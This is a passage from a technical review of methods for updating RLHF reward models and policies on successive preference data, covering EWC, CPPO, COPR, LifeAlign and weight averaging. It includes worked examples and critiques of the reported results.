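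The model gained 10.2 points on the old test set in the second stage. The researchers froze most of the model and added a module that estimates a generator's ability from its pictures. They trained on the new aesthetic pairs and on unlabelled pictures from four generators of different quality. If many old test pairs compare pictures from different generators, estimating which generator is stronger would often be enough to pick the winner. This stage is an interesting way to widen a reward model's range, but it offers little evidence about how to prevent forgetting.

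Some of this should transfer to text, because the loss is the same Bradley-Terry loss and the formula works on the gradients of any network. The numbers are a poor guide to results on text, though, because pictures by a better generator are mostly a new domain, and there was no sign that people had reversed their judgments of the old pictures. The method also needs the old data, here 285,000 pairs, so it doesn't help a developer who no longer has that data. A developer who still has it could instead pool it with the new pairs.

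For text, label cleaning and the spread of scores matter more than the headline accuracies. A developer who used last year's reward model to filter this year's comparisons would tend to discard the ones where people had changed their minds. After the orthogonal gradient training, the standard deviation of scores among pictures for the same prompt doubled for Qwen-Image, from 2.79 to 5.63, but rose only 3% for an older generator. The optimal policy depends on exp(r/β), so doubling the differences between scores has the same effect as halving β. If a text reward model behaved this way, the next round of reinforcement learning would unintentionally push the policy about twice as hard on prompts from the new domain as on the rest.

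### Protecting a preference that has gone out of date

Penalties and projections resist change without regard to whether the change is a mistake. Take the earlier example of 8,000 old comparisons, 90% for answer A, followed by 2,000 new ones, 80% for answer B. Treat the score gap between A and B as the model's only weight. The old data puts it at ln 9 = 2.20, and its Fisher information, summed over the old comparisons, is 8,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 720. An update on the new comparisons with the EWC penalty at full strength then minimises

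−400 ln p − 1,600 ln(1 − p) + 360 · (gap − 2.20)²

The minimum lies at a gap of about 0.82, which gives A a 69% probability of winning. This is better than the 76% from pooling, but the model still wrongly favors A. Without a penalty, the updated model would follow the new comparisons and give A 20%. B wins only if the developer cuts λ below about 0.38, which weakens the protection of every other preference by the same factor. Orthogonal gradients would do worse because, once the gap had moved slightly from its old optimum, the old and new gradients would point in opposite directions and the formula would cancel the update.

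### Recent work on text reward models

Few published tests seem to train a text reward model on successive sets of human comparisons with one of these protections. The most direct is the two-round experiment on Reddit summaries. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning for language models, lists CPPO and LifeAlign under reinforcement learning for successive preferences. Both add their protection to the policy's training. Nie and colleagues pooled their batches and started their preference models from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B.

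Several papers from 2025 and 2026 keep updating a text reward model, but they do so to follow the policy as it changes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current policy's answers during PPO. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between training the policy and training the reward model on comparisons of the policy's outputs, with no additional human labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a small component that takes in the policy's internal activations and is retrained every round, so the whole model doesn't have to be. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) presents such joint updating as the direction of the field. However, a reward model that learns from the policy's answers without new human judgments cannot detect changes in what people want.

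Other methods leave the main weights unchanged and put the new preferences in a small separate set of weights or in the model's input. *FLoRA* (2025) uses low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, to fit a reward function to new preferences about simulated robot tasks such as closing a drawer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) puts example comparisons in the reward model's input, and the model infers from them what the labeller wants. Its main finding is that ordinary in-context learning from such pairs isn't enough, so the model needs special preparation for the task. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an approach between these two for personalised reward models. A user's comparisons update a small set of "fast weights" while the model is in use, and the rest of the model is trained beforehand to use them. The developer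 can then discard one user's fast weights without affecting what the model learned from everyone else.

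## Updating the policy with CPPO

The policy can forget even when its reward model doesn't. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues presented continual proximal policy optimisation (CPPO), which protects against forgetting during the policy's own training. It modifies PPO, which already limits how fast a policy can change.

### What ordinary PPO limits

In each round of PPO, the policy writes a batch of answers, and a separate network called the critic predicts their scores. The actual score minus the prediction is the advantage, A, which is positive when an answer scored higher than predicted. Training raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

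Writing answers is slow, so developers want to take several training steps on each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warned that doing this without a limit often changes the policy destructively. Their limit uses the ratio between a token's probability under the policy in training and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch:

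learning term = min(ratio · A, clip(ratio, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

The clip function holds the ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is 1, raising the ratio from 1.0 to 1.2 improves the term, but beyond 1.2 the term is flat. If A is −1, the term stops improving once the ratio falls to 0.8. The minimum matters when a step has moved the ratio in the wrong direction. With A = −1 and a ratio of 1.5, clipping alone would give a constant −1.2, but the minimum is −1.5, so training still pushes the ratio back down.

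On seven simulated robotics tasks, the average score was −0.39 with no limit on policy changes, 0.82 with clipping, and 0.74 with the best version of a KL penalty. Scores were scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1.

Clipping does little to protect old preferences because PPO measures change from the policy at the start of each round. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten rounds becomes 6.2 times as likely without ever exceeding a 20% limit. The KL penalty in the standard RLHF objective restrains the total change, but it preserves the reference model's bad answers as strongly as its good ones.

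### The CPPO objective

Zhang and colleagues start from a common method in continual reinforcement learning, which maximises the new reward minus the KL divergence from the previous stage's policy on the previous stage's prompts. They concentrate learning on answers the policy is likely to give, since users seldom see the others, and retention on the previous policy's high-reward answers, since there is little point in preserving bad ones. "Likely" and "high-reward" both mean more than k standard deviations above the mean.

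Few answers pass these tests, so the researchers replaced them with two positive weights for every answer, α for learning and β for retention:

maximise the average of [α · learning term − β · retention term − c · critic's squared error]

retention term = (log new probability − log previous probability)²

The learning term is the same as in PPO, and c is a constant. Setting α to 1 and β to 0 for every answer gives ordinary PPO. If a token had a probability of 0.20 under the previous policy, raising that probability to 0.25 adds 0.05 to the retention term, and lowering it to 0.05 adds 1.92.

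CPPO uses the squared difference instead of the KL divergence to save memory. An exact KL divergence needs the previous policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in every answer. With 512 summaries per batch, up to 50 tokens per summary and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that is 1.28 billion numbers, or 2.56 GB at two bytes each. Storing only the probabilities of the generated tokens takes 51 KB. (The paper gives 1.28 GB and about 26 KB, half the correct figures for its stated number format, but the 50,000-fold saving is right.) Little is lost when updates are small, because the squared difference, averaged over tokens sampled from the previous policy, is then about twice the KL divergence, though any single batch gives a noisier estimate.

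The training procedure also departs from the derivation in a more important way. The derivation applies retention to old prompts, but the researchers assume the old data is unavailable, so the procedure computes both terms from the policy's answers to current prompts. CPPO therefore never directly checks that answers to the old prompts have stayed the same. It keeps the policy close to its previous behaviour on the new prompts and relies on the shared weights to preserve its behaviour on the old ones. That is plausible when both datasets consist of Reddit posts to summarise, but less so when the new dataset is about something else.

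### Sorting answers into five types

CPPO sets the two weights by comparing each answer's probability and reward with the batch means. A value counts as high if it is at least 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and low if it is at least 0.85 below.

| Type | Probability | Reward | Learning weight α | Retention weight β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-performance | High | High | Raised | Raised |
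| Overfitting | High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| High-variance | Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Noisy | Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |
| Normal | Either value in the middle band | Either value in the middle band | 1 | 1 |

An overfitting answer is a bad one that the policy often writes, so retaining the policy's behavior would preserve a fault. A high-variance answer is a good one that the policy rarely writes, and retention would keep it rare. The researchers give noisy answers less weight because learning from them may encourage the policy to exploit errors in the reward model. If probability and reward were independent and normally distributed, about 84% of answers would be classed as normal, and the special weights would apply to the rest.

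The weights have two versions. The heuristic version measures distance from the batch mean in units of 0.85 standard deviations. A raised weight equals this distance, capped at 2.5, and a lowered weight equals 2 minus this distance, with a minimum of 0.5. α depends on probability and β on reward.

Suppose the summaries in a batch have a mean probability per token of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and a mean reward of 2.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The middle bands run from 0.315 to 0.485 for probability and from 1.15 to 2.85 for reward. A summary with a probability of 0.55 and a reward of 0.6 is an overfitting sample. Its probability is 0.15 above the mean, so α is 0.15/0.085 = 1.76. Its reward is 1.4 below the mean, so β would be 2 − 1.4/0.85 = 0.35, but it is raised to its minimum of 0.5.

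Suppose a token in that summary has an advantage of −1 and its ratio has already fallen to 0.9. With both weights at 1, the learning term lowers the token's log-probability with a gradient of 0.90, and the retention term raises it with a gradient of 0.21. CPPO's weights change these gradients to 1.59 and 0.11, so the learning gradient grows from about 4 times the retention gradient to about 15 times.

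The heuristic formulas printed in the paper give wrong values for high-variance answers. A low probability makes α negative, which would train the policy away from a good answer, and a high reward makes β at least 3, though the aim was to lower it. Using the absolute distance from the mean fixes both errors and was presumably intended.

The other version learns the weights again for each batch. Each answer has its own α and β, limited to between 0.5 and 2.5, and gradient descent adjusts them to minimise a loss. One part of the loss pulls every weight towards 1, and another is lower when the weights follow the orderings in the table. Learning the weights took about 8 seconds a batch with the smallest GPT-2 model, compared with about 400 seconds for generating the answers. The researchers introduced learned weights to make the method more adaptive, but the loss treats all answers of the same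 type alike, so nothing in it pushes α higher for an extreme case of overfitting than for a borderline one.

Both versions of CPPO compare raw rewards across a batch of different posts, although rewards for different prompts have no common zero point. A mediocre summary can count as high-reward just because the reward model gives every summary of that post a high score. PPO's critic can learn to predict these offsets, so sorting answers by advantage instead of reward would reduce the problem.

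### Results on Reddit summaries

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 policy on the two Reddit datasets in order, usually with rewards from the MAS-protected reward model. The reference model, again the larger model trained on all the comparisons, scored the summaries. They also tested eight other ways of stabilizing PPO, including EWC on the policy's weights and HN-PPO, in which a second network generates the policy's weights.

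| Method | Relationships forum, after stage 1 | Other forums, after stage 2 | Change on relationships forum during stage 2 | All test posts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unprotected reward model | 2.63 | 2.55 | −0.14 | 2.50 |
| PPO, MAS reward model | 2.63 | 2.69 | −0.08 | 2.61 |
| Pooled retraining with PPO | 2.63 | 2.73 | −0.06 | 2.67 |
| PPO with EWC | 2.83 | 2.82 | −0.04 | 2.80 |
| HN-PPO | 2.86 | 2.87 | −0.03 | 2.85 |
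| CPPO, heuristic weights | 3.02 | 2.98 | +0.16 | 3.10 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 3.18 | 3.09 | +0.16 | 3.21 |
| Human-written summaries | 2.96 | 2.81 | n/a | 2.90 |

CPPO with learned weights finished 0.54 points ahead of pooled retraining, the usual upper bound. But most of that lead was already there after the first stage, when the policy had no earlier preferences to forget and CPPO was 0.55 points ahead of PPO. CPPO seems to be a better optimiser than PPO in this setting, whether or not the data arrives in stages. A fair test of sequential training would also train the pooled model with CPPO's weights, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

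The gain on the relationships forum during stage 2 is also hard to interpret. Stage 2 trained the policy further on the same task, judged by the same standards, so some improvement on the old forum is unsurprising. Without a comparison policy trained for equally long on the relationships forum alone, we can't say how much of the gain came from CPPO's handling of old knowledge.

The ablations support the idea that the retention term mainly stabilises training. With learning weights but no retention term, the policy scored only 2.01 after the first stage, worse than ordinary PPO. With equally strong retention for every answer it scored 2.48, no better than PPO. With varying retention weights and α fixed at 1, it scored 2.84. Nearly all the benefit therefore depends on relaxing retention for the right answers, and it appears in the first stage, when the "previous policy" is just the model before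 any preference training.

CPPO's lead over the other methods depends somewhat on its settings. In the sensitivity tests, the chosen settings gave the highest score on the second dataset with both heuristic and learned weights. Other settings scored as low as 2.81 with heuristic weights and 2.82 with learned weights, below HN-PPO's 2.87. But the gain on the old forum stayed between 0.15 and 0.17.

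The reference model's scores may be unreliable. By the end, CPPO with learned weights scored about 3.34 on the relationships forum, higher than both ChatGPT (3.30) and the human-written summaries (2.96), which is suspicious for a small GPT-2 model. The reference model learned from the same comparisons as the reward models, so a policy that exploited errors common to both would score well. The researchers did find that when they trained the policy for far longer, the reward model's scores rose well above the reference model's. CPPO's summaries also shared fewer words with the human-written ones than summaries from pooled retraining did (a ROUGE overlap score of 0.179, compared with 0.200).

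People also rated CPPO's summaries higher than PPO's, but by less than the reference scores would suggest. On 100 posts, summaries from a larger GPT-2 model trained with CPPO averaged 4.73, compared with 4.37 for PPO, 4.76 for ChatGPT and 4.90 for humans. The difference between CPPO and PPO is probably real (p = 0.037), but this test did not measure forgetting.

### Less similar datasets

Zhang and colleagues built a harder sequence from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains answers to questions on 18 Reddit forums. They trained a reward model on each forum, tested it on the others, and used the results to sort the forums into three groups between which reward models transferred poorly. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the groups in order, and an automatic judge scored its answers from 0 to 1.

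| Method | Average score at the end | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.874 | 0.020 |
| CPPO, heuristic weights | 0.883 | 0.018 |
| CPPO, learned weights | 0.890 | 0.016 |
| Pooled retraining | 0.879 | 0.003 |

CPPO no longer improved on old data as it learned new data, and pooled retraining forgot the least. Across three random seeds, the averages vary by over 0.04 and the forgetting figures for PPO and CPPO by about 0.03, so the experiment can't distinguish CPPO from PPO on either measure. The researchers report that larger reward models also made ordinary PPO more stable, which would leave less instability for CPPO to correct.

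The tasks differed even more in *COPR*, whose first author, Han Zhang, also led the CPPO work. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model learned to answer questions, then to summarise Reddit posts, then to continue film reviews in a positive tone. CPPO had an average score of 0.742 and a forgetting score of 0.031, while retraining on the pooled data averaged 0.786. The researchers attributed CPPO's lower score to its reward model, because MAS works less well across different tasks than across different domains of a single task. They were promoting a newer method but had no obvious reason to run their own earlier one badly.

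### When successive reward models disagree

Retention is supposed to protect answers that deserved a high reward under the old preferences, but CPPO's formula uses the current reward model to identify them. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that successive reward models agree about old prompts. The assumption is reasonable for the Reddit summaries, since MAS preserved most of the reward model's accuracy on the relationships forum. But it is false in their own COVID-19 example, and none of their experiments includes a reversed judgment.

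Suppose the policy usually gives answer A, which labellers used to favour, and the new comparisons favour B. If the reward model has learned the new preference, A becomes a likely answer with a low reward. CPPO treats this as overfitting, so it strengthens the learning that makes A rarer and weakens the retention that would preserve it. B is a rare answer with a high reward, so CPPO strengthens learning for B too, as the developer wants.

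CPPO would make the same adjustments if people still favoured A but the reward model had lost that preference through forgetting. It would then train the policy away from a good answer more strongly. Protecting the reward model lowers that risk but raises the risk of reinforcing outdated answers. In the earlier example with a full-strength EWC penalty, the updated reward model still gave A a 69% chance of beating B after people had come to prefer B. If A's reward were high enough, CPPO would class it as high-performance and raise both weights.

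*Beyond Static Models* argues that when the targets of alignment change, the main problem is conflict between preferences, not just forgetting. It credits CPPO with a form of temporal weighting, which sets how far new preference data should override old data. This gives CPPO too much credit, because α and β depend on an answer's probability and reward, not on when anyone expressed a preference. CPPO can respond to a change of opinion only if the reward model already reflects it, and only on questions in the current prompts.

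## Updating the policy without reinforcement learning

CPPO needs a reward model that keeps working after each new dataset, whereas COPR (continual optimal policy regularisation) uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. Like DPO, COPR trains the policy directly on ranked answers, but it first calculates a target for how strongly the policy should favour the better answer, and trains the policy to that target and no further. The developer also keeps some of the targets from earlier datasets and uses them to limit how far the policy drifts during later updates.

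### A target for each pair

The formula for the optimal policy, with the previous policy as its reference, includes Z, the sum over every possible answer that nobody can compute. *COPR* avoids Z by considering only the answers in the dataset. For a prompt with answers A and B, the relative probability of A is its probability divided by the sum of the two. Z then appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and cancels:

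target(A) = previous(A) · exp(a_A/β) / (previous(A) · exp(a_A/β) + previous(B) · exp(a_B/β))

Here a_A is A's advantage, its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The average cancels as Z does, so the arbitrary zero point of reward scores doesn't affect the relative probabilities, which the researchers call the sampling distribution.

Suppose labellers prefer A, but the previous policy assigns relative probabilities of 0.4 to A and 0.6 to B. With advantages of +0.5 and −0.5 and β = 1, the term for A is 0.4 × 1.649 = 0.659 and the term for B is 0.6 × 0.607 = 0.364. The target for A is therefore 0.659/(0.659 + 0.364) = 0.644.

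The researchers prove that a policy which matches these targets on every possible set of answers is the optimal policy. Real datasets fall far short of this, often with only two answers per prompt. A policy could also reach 0.644 by making both answers a thousand times less likely and moving the probability to answers that nobody has compared. The researchers found that training went badly when the combined probability of the ranked answers fell, so they added an ordinary supervised loss on the top-ranked answer to keep it likely.

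### Rewards without a reward model

The advantages must come from the rankings alone. The researchers consider a reward model in the earliest steps of training, when all its scores are near zero. Every comparison then pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by the same amount, so the scores are evenly spaced by rank. With four answers, they are proportional to −3, −1, 1 and 3.

The 2024 preprint of *COPR* used fixed advantages, which are ±0.5 for two answers, as in the example. The 2025 version draws the size of the advantage at random for each prompt. It assumes that the rewards of n answers are independent draws from a uniform distribution, so the gap between the highest and the lowest follows a Beta(n − 1, 2) distribution. For two answers, the gap is between 0 and 1 and averages one third. The target in the example could then fall anywhere between 0.40 and 0.83, and a draw of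 one third gives 0.57.

The bound keeps the targets away from 0 and 1, as the researchers intended, but the draw doesn't depend on how clear the preference was. A pair that every labeller would judge the same way gets its target from the same distribution as a pair that splits them evenly, whereas a trained reward model can learn to distinguish the two.

The loss also changed between versions. The preprint minimised the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities and the targets, while the 2025 version minimises the average of (log relative probability − log target)² over the answers. The KL divergence weights each answer by the policy's probability, so a good answer with a low probability adds little to the loss. If the policy gives the preferred answer 0.05 and the target is 0.125, the KL loss is 0.03, compared with 0.12 if the policy gives it 0.5 and the target is 0.73. With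 squared logs, the first case has the larger loss, at 0.42 compared with 0.26. Relative probabilities near zero are common, because a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one unless the developer corrects for length.

### Old targets as constraints

At each stage the developer saves a sample of the dataset, 5% by default, with the targets. When the next dataset arrives, training minimises the loss on the new pairs, subject to one constraint for each old dataset. The policy's average loss against that dataset's stored targets must not exceed its value at the start of the stage.

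A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces each constraint. It is a weight on the amount by which the old loss exceeds its threshold, and it changes during training:

total loss = (new loss + Σ λ · excess) / (1 + Σ λ)

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · excess

Suppose the old loss was 0.05 at the start of the stage and has since risen to 0.25, an excess of 0.20. With λ = 1 and a step size α of 0.5, λ rises to 1.11. If the excess stays at 0.20, λ reaches 1.89 after five steps, and the old pairs then have about 65% of the weight in the total loss. Once the old loss drops below 0.05, the excess is negative, so λ shrinks and the new pairs' share of the weight grows again.

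The developer measures the threshold again at every stage, so small losses can accumulate. If stage 2 ends with the constraint slightly broken, the threshold for stage 3 is based on that worse performance. The constraint also applies to an average, so the policy can get worse on some old preferences as long as it improves on others.

### Why DPO overfits replayed pairs

DPO with replay trains on the same stored pairs, but its loss has no target. The table tracks the example pair, with the previous policy as DPO's reference and β = 1.

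| Relative probability of A | DPO's loss | COPR's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.64 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.99 | 0.007 | 6.5 |

Each replay under DPO raises A's probability further, whereas COPR's loss would pull it back to 0.64. If the developer also updates DPO's reference model to the latest policy at each stage, as Bhandari and colleagues did, the loss on a replayed pair returns to 0.69 even when the policy already gives A a 99% probability, and training starts raising A's probability again.

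During training, DPO widened the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers in the stored pairs, while COPR kept it in a moderate range. DPO's answers also became repetitive. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.419 for DPO with replay, 0.661 for COPR and 0.686 for human text. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether to do something about slugs climbing the trees. The DPO model replied only "They sure are pretty", while the COPR model recommended mulch and a slug trap. The researchers picked the examples, so the diversity figures are better evidence.

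RRHF, another ranking method, also avoids continually widening the gap between the answers' probabilities, because its loss is zero once the preferred answer is more probable. With replay, it forgot about as little as COPR on the benchmark described next, but it learned less, with an average score of 0.725 compared with COPR's 0.778.

### The TIL-HF benchmark

TIL-HF (task-incremental learning for human feedback) is the three-task sequence on which CPPO trailed pooled retraining. Its tasks, in training order, are question answering from HH-RLHF (35,200 examples), Reddit summaries (14,800) and film reviews (24,900). A different automatic judge scored each task from 0 to 1 on 1,000 test prompts. The film-review judge was a small sentiment classifier, so its scores measure positive sentiment more than human preference.

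These are the final scores in the 2025 version:

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews | Average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning in sequence | 0.772 | 0.771 | 0.580 | 0.708 | 0.043 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with EWC | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 0.013 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 | 0.742 | 0.031 |
| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 | 0.758 | 0.024 |
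| COPR with 5% stored | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 | 0.778 | 0.019 |
| Pooled retraining | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 | 0.786 | n/a |

(Both versions of the paper print an average of 0.720 for plain sequential fine-tuning, but its three scores average 0.708.)

Pooled retraining scored 0.001 to 0.012 higher than COPR on every task, but its scores varied by 0.04 to 0.07 across runs, so the experiment can't reliably show which is better. COPR scored 0.020 higher than DPO with replay, and both have much smaller error bars than pooled retraining.

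EWC has the lowest forgetting in the table, although its average is well below COPR's. Forgetting is measured from each method's own best score, so a method that learned little can show only a little forgetting. On questions and summaries together, EWC's score fell from a best of about 0.79 to 0.78, while COPR's fell from about 0.85 to 0.83, still above EWC's best. The pattern is stronger in the preprint, where COPR has forgetting of 0.029 and an average score of 0.774. The comparison also favours COPR for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The EWC model trained only on the preferred answers and kept no old data, while COPR also learned from the rejected answers and had its stored sample.

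The ablations suggest that most of COPR's lead over DPO comes from the changing multipliers. If λ stays at 1, the threshold has no effect on training, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient. The constraint then amounts to ordinary replay of the stored targets. COPR averaged 0.759 this way, and 0.752 in another run with replay in place of the constraints. DPO with replay averaged 0.758. Without protection for old data, the average was 0.712. So bounded targets alone didn't improve the scores over DPO, though they may well explain the more varied answers. The researchers didn't try DPO with adaptive weights on its replayed pairs, which might close the gap.

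GPT-4 and human assessors also rated the answers, and both favoured COPR. The human assessors revised GPT-4's ratings, though, so the two evaluations are not independent.

On the less varied test with 18 Reddit forums, COPR averaged 0.877 with forgetting of 0.001, too close to pooled retraining and CPPO to distinguish the three methods. On the same test, an earlier version of *COPR* added a scoring output to the policy and used its scores in place of human labels for one group of forums. The final average was 0.902, compared with 0.897 with human labels throughout, which is encouraging, at least for forums with similar tastes.

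### How much old data to keep, and in what order to learn

The preprint reports tests of COPR with different amounts of stored data. By the third stage, the two earlier datasets together contain 50,000 examples, so 1% is 500.

| Share of old data stored | Examples by stage 3 | Average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| 2% | 1,000 | 0.778 | 0.022 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 0.774 | 0.029 |
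| 10% | 5,000 | 0.784 | 0.019 |

The researchers conclude that COPR is not notably sensitive to the amount of stored data. The results support this for shares of 2% and above, where they don't rise steadily as the share grows. But going from 1% to 10% halved the forgetting and added 0.020 to the average, more than COPR's 0.016 lead over DPO with replay in the same version. The researchers didn't vary the replay size for DPO, so the tests can't show which method makes better use of a small sample.

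Task order mattered about as much. Across four orders, COPR's average ranged from 0.762 to 0.784 and its forgetting from 0.027 to 0.049. Both were worst when the order was summaries, questions, then film reviews. The other methods were run only in the default order.

### LifeAlign

In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained on six datasets because they considered two or three too few to test how a model handles changing preferences. Their method modifies the DPO loss and edits the weight changes after each training stage.

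The modified loss multiplies DPO's by a gate:

loss = −(1 − p)² · log p

Here p = σ(margin), and the margin is DPO's implicit reward for the preferred answer minus that for the rejected one. The gate shrinks as the policy becomes more confident in the preferred answer, so training has little effect on pairs the policy has already learned. At a margin of 2, the gradient is 0.005, compared with 0.12 for DPO. At a margin of −2, where the policy ranks the pair incorrectly, the gradient is 1.08, compared with 0.88 for DPO.

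For new pairs, where the margin is about zero, the gate is 0.25, not close to 1 as Li and colleagues describe it. The gradient there is 0.30, compared with 0.50 for DPO, so new pairs also get weaker updates. The gate distinguishes mastered pairs from new ones only if the reference model stays fixed. If the reference is reset to the latest policy at each stage, every pair starts that stage with a margin of zero, however well the policy already handles it.

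Training combines the loss with a fixed-size replay buffer. After each stage, the developer adds a random 20% of the new data to the buffer and, once it is full, discards the oldest examples, so the earliest preferences are the first to lose its protection against forgetting.

The second part treats the weight changes from a stage as a memory to clean up before storing. Training uses low-rank adaptation, so the changes are small matrices. Li and colleagues process them in three steps:

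1. They split each matrix into components by singular value decomposition, which orders them by size, and keep the fewest that hold 90% of the total squared size. If the singular values were 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, they would keep the first two, which hold 91%.
2. They find the part of the remaining change that lies in the directions of earlier stages' changes, and halve it.
3. They add the result to the model's weights and store a copy for use in later stages.

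In two dimensions, suppose an earlier stage moved the weights by (1, 0) and the new stage moves them by (−2, 3). The overlapping part is (−2, 0), and removing half of it gives an edited change of (−1, 3). Li and colleagues call the overlapping part conflict, but the rule would also turn a change of (2, 3), which agrees with the earlier one, into (1, 3). The orthogonal gradient method in *HPSv3++* applies only when the old and new gradients disagree. Even if the weight changes from the two stages were orthogonal, answers to old prompts could still change.

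### LifeAlign's results

The six datasets cover general instructions, answers by human experts, harmlessness, helpfulness, a further safety set and factual accuracy, in that order. The harmlessness and helpfulness data come from HH-RLHF. Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on each in turn, and DeepSeek-V3 graded its answers against reference answers. These are average grades out of 100 after the last stage:

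| Method | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 44.5 | −9.2 |
| CPPO, reimplemented | 46.1 | −10.2 |
| EWC | 46.2 | −11.8 |
| Replay | 49.1 | −6.7 |
| LifeAlign | 57.4 | +1.3 |
| Pooled training | 57.0 | n/a |

(The first average is the mean of the six task scores, which the paper prints as 39.7.)

LifeAlign matches pooled training on average over six tasks, but it scored higher on the further safety set (64.7 against 60.1) and lower on helpfulness (46.5 against 54.0). A model trained on the helpfulness data alone scored 55.1 on helpfulness. LifeAlign's policy seems to have lost some helpfulness by becoming safer, which is the interference that Bhandari and colleagues measured between the two halves of HH-RLHF.

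Most of LifeAlign's gain over replay came from editing the weights. Replay alone scored 49.1, adding only the modified loss raised this to 51.8, and adding only the weight editing raised it to 55.6. LifeAlign's advantage over replay varied with the starting model. It was 8.3 points with Qwen, 3.5 with Llama 3.1 and 0.7 with Mistral, and the paper gives no error bars. When the researchers reversed the order of the datasets, LifeAlign still had slightly positive backward transfer (+0.5), compared with −3.4 for replay. They didn't test COPR, so it isn't yet known which of the two methods is better.

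### What each method has to store

| Method | Old prompts and answers | Other storage |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled retraining | All of them | None |
| EWC or MAS | None | An old value and an importance for every weight |
| CPPO | None | The previous policy, and a reward model with its weight importances |
| DPO with replay | A sample | The reference model |
| COPR | A sample, 5% by default | A few numbers per example, and the previous policy until it has scored the new pairs |
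| LifeAlign | A buffer of fixed size | The reference model, and a small set of weight changes for each earlier stage |

For a 7-billion-parameter policy, EWC stores 14 billion numbers, while COPR stores a few thousand numbers plus the text of its examples. The deletion deadlines that rule out pooling apply to stored examples, so they also rule out COPR and LifeAlign as published, unless the examples come from paid labellers. For this reason, Li and colleagues name a version without replay as future work.

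### Stored pairs that are out of date

Neither paper tests what happens when people reverse an earlier judgment. Suppose the first dataset raised A's target from 0.40 to 0.644, and labellers in the second prefer B. The two rewards cancel, as in the chained formula, and A's target returns to 0.40.

If the old pair is in the stored sample, the constraint also pulls A back towards 0.644. COPR treats any conflict between the new loss and a constraint as catastrophic forgetting. A few reversed pairs might barely change the average, but with many of them λ would rise for as long as the policy followed the new labellers. LifeAlign has the same problem. Its loss pushes hardest on replayed pairs that the policy now gets "wrong", and its weight editing halves any change that undoes an earlier one.

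Stored examples have an advantage over stored weights, since a developer can read them and, before the next update, delete those on which opinion has changed. EWC's importance values and LifeAlign's saved weight changes don't allow this, because each number in them mixes the effects of many old pairs.

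## Averaging the weights of earlier and later models

LifeAlign edits the weight changes from each stage before adding them to the model. Weight averaging, also called model merging, is a simpler operation on the same numbers. The developer trains on the new preference data with no protection against forgetting, and afterwards averages every weight with its value in the earlier model:

merged = (1 − α) · earlier + α · later

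Setting α to 0 returns the earlier model, and setting it to 1 returns the later one.

Averaging requires a copy of the earlier model but no old prompts or answers, so a developer can use it after the old comparisons are gone. The merged model is the same size as each of the original models and takes no more compute to run. The developer can choose α after training by testing several merged models, whereas each new strength for a penalty on weight changes requires another training run.

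### Why averages of fine-tuned models often work

Averaging the weights of two good models can produce a bad one, but it can work well if both were fine-tuned from the same model. For example, if a model has one weight, θ, and multiplies its input by θ², and the correct multiple is 4, then both θ = 2 and θ = −2 are perfect. But their average is 0, which turns every input into zero. If two developers instead fine-tune copies of a model with θ = 1.5 and stop at 1.9 and 2.1, their models multiply by 3.61 and 4.41, and the average, 2.0, multiplies by exactly 4.

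The weights of language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model can usually be averaged without losing accuracy, a property called linear mode connectivity. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) tested this for reward models in *WARM*. Halfway between two fine-tuned models, for example, accuracy on a test set was at least the mean of their two accuracies. The property fails for networks trained from scratch, even when they start from the same random weights. Ramé and colleagues explain that shared pre-training keeps the fine-tuned models in a single bowl-shaped region of the loss.

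An average of two models can outperform both, as in the example. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, analyse a simplified setting in which each model relies on a set of features, any of which may fail. If the two models do the same task with entirely different features, averaging them helps as much as doubling the number of features. Averaging doesn't help if they use the same features or if their tasks have nothing in common.

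Averaging is also closely related to the plain L2 penalty. In the earlier one-weight example, the old loss was lowest at θ = 1 and the new loss at θ = 3. Averaging gives θ = 1 + 2α, the same result as a penalty of strength λ when α = 1/(1 + λ). Averaging also shares the penalty's weakness, because a single α treats every weight alike. In the two-weight example, where the old loss had curvatures of 9 and 0.1, the best single α is 0.18, which makes the old and new losses sum to 3.28. Using a separate α for each weight, 0.10 and 0.91, lowers the total to 1.98.

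### Recovering abilities lost to preference training

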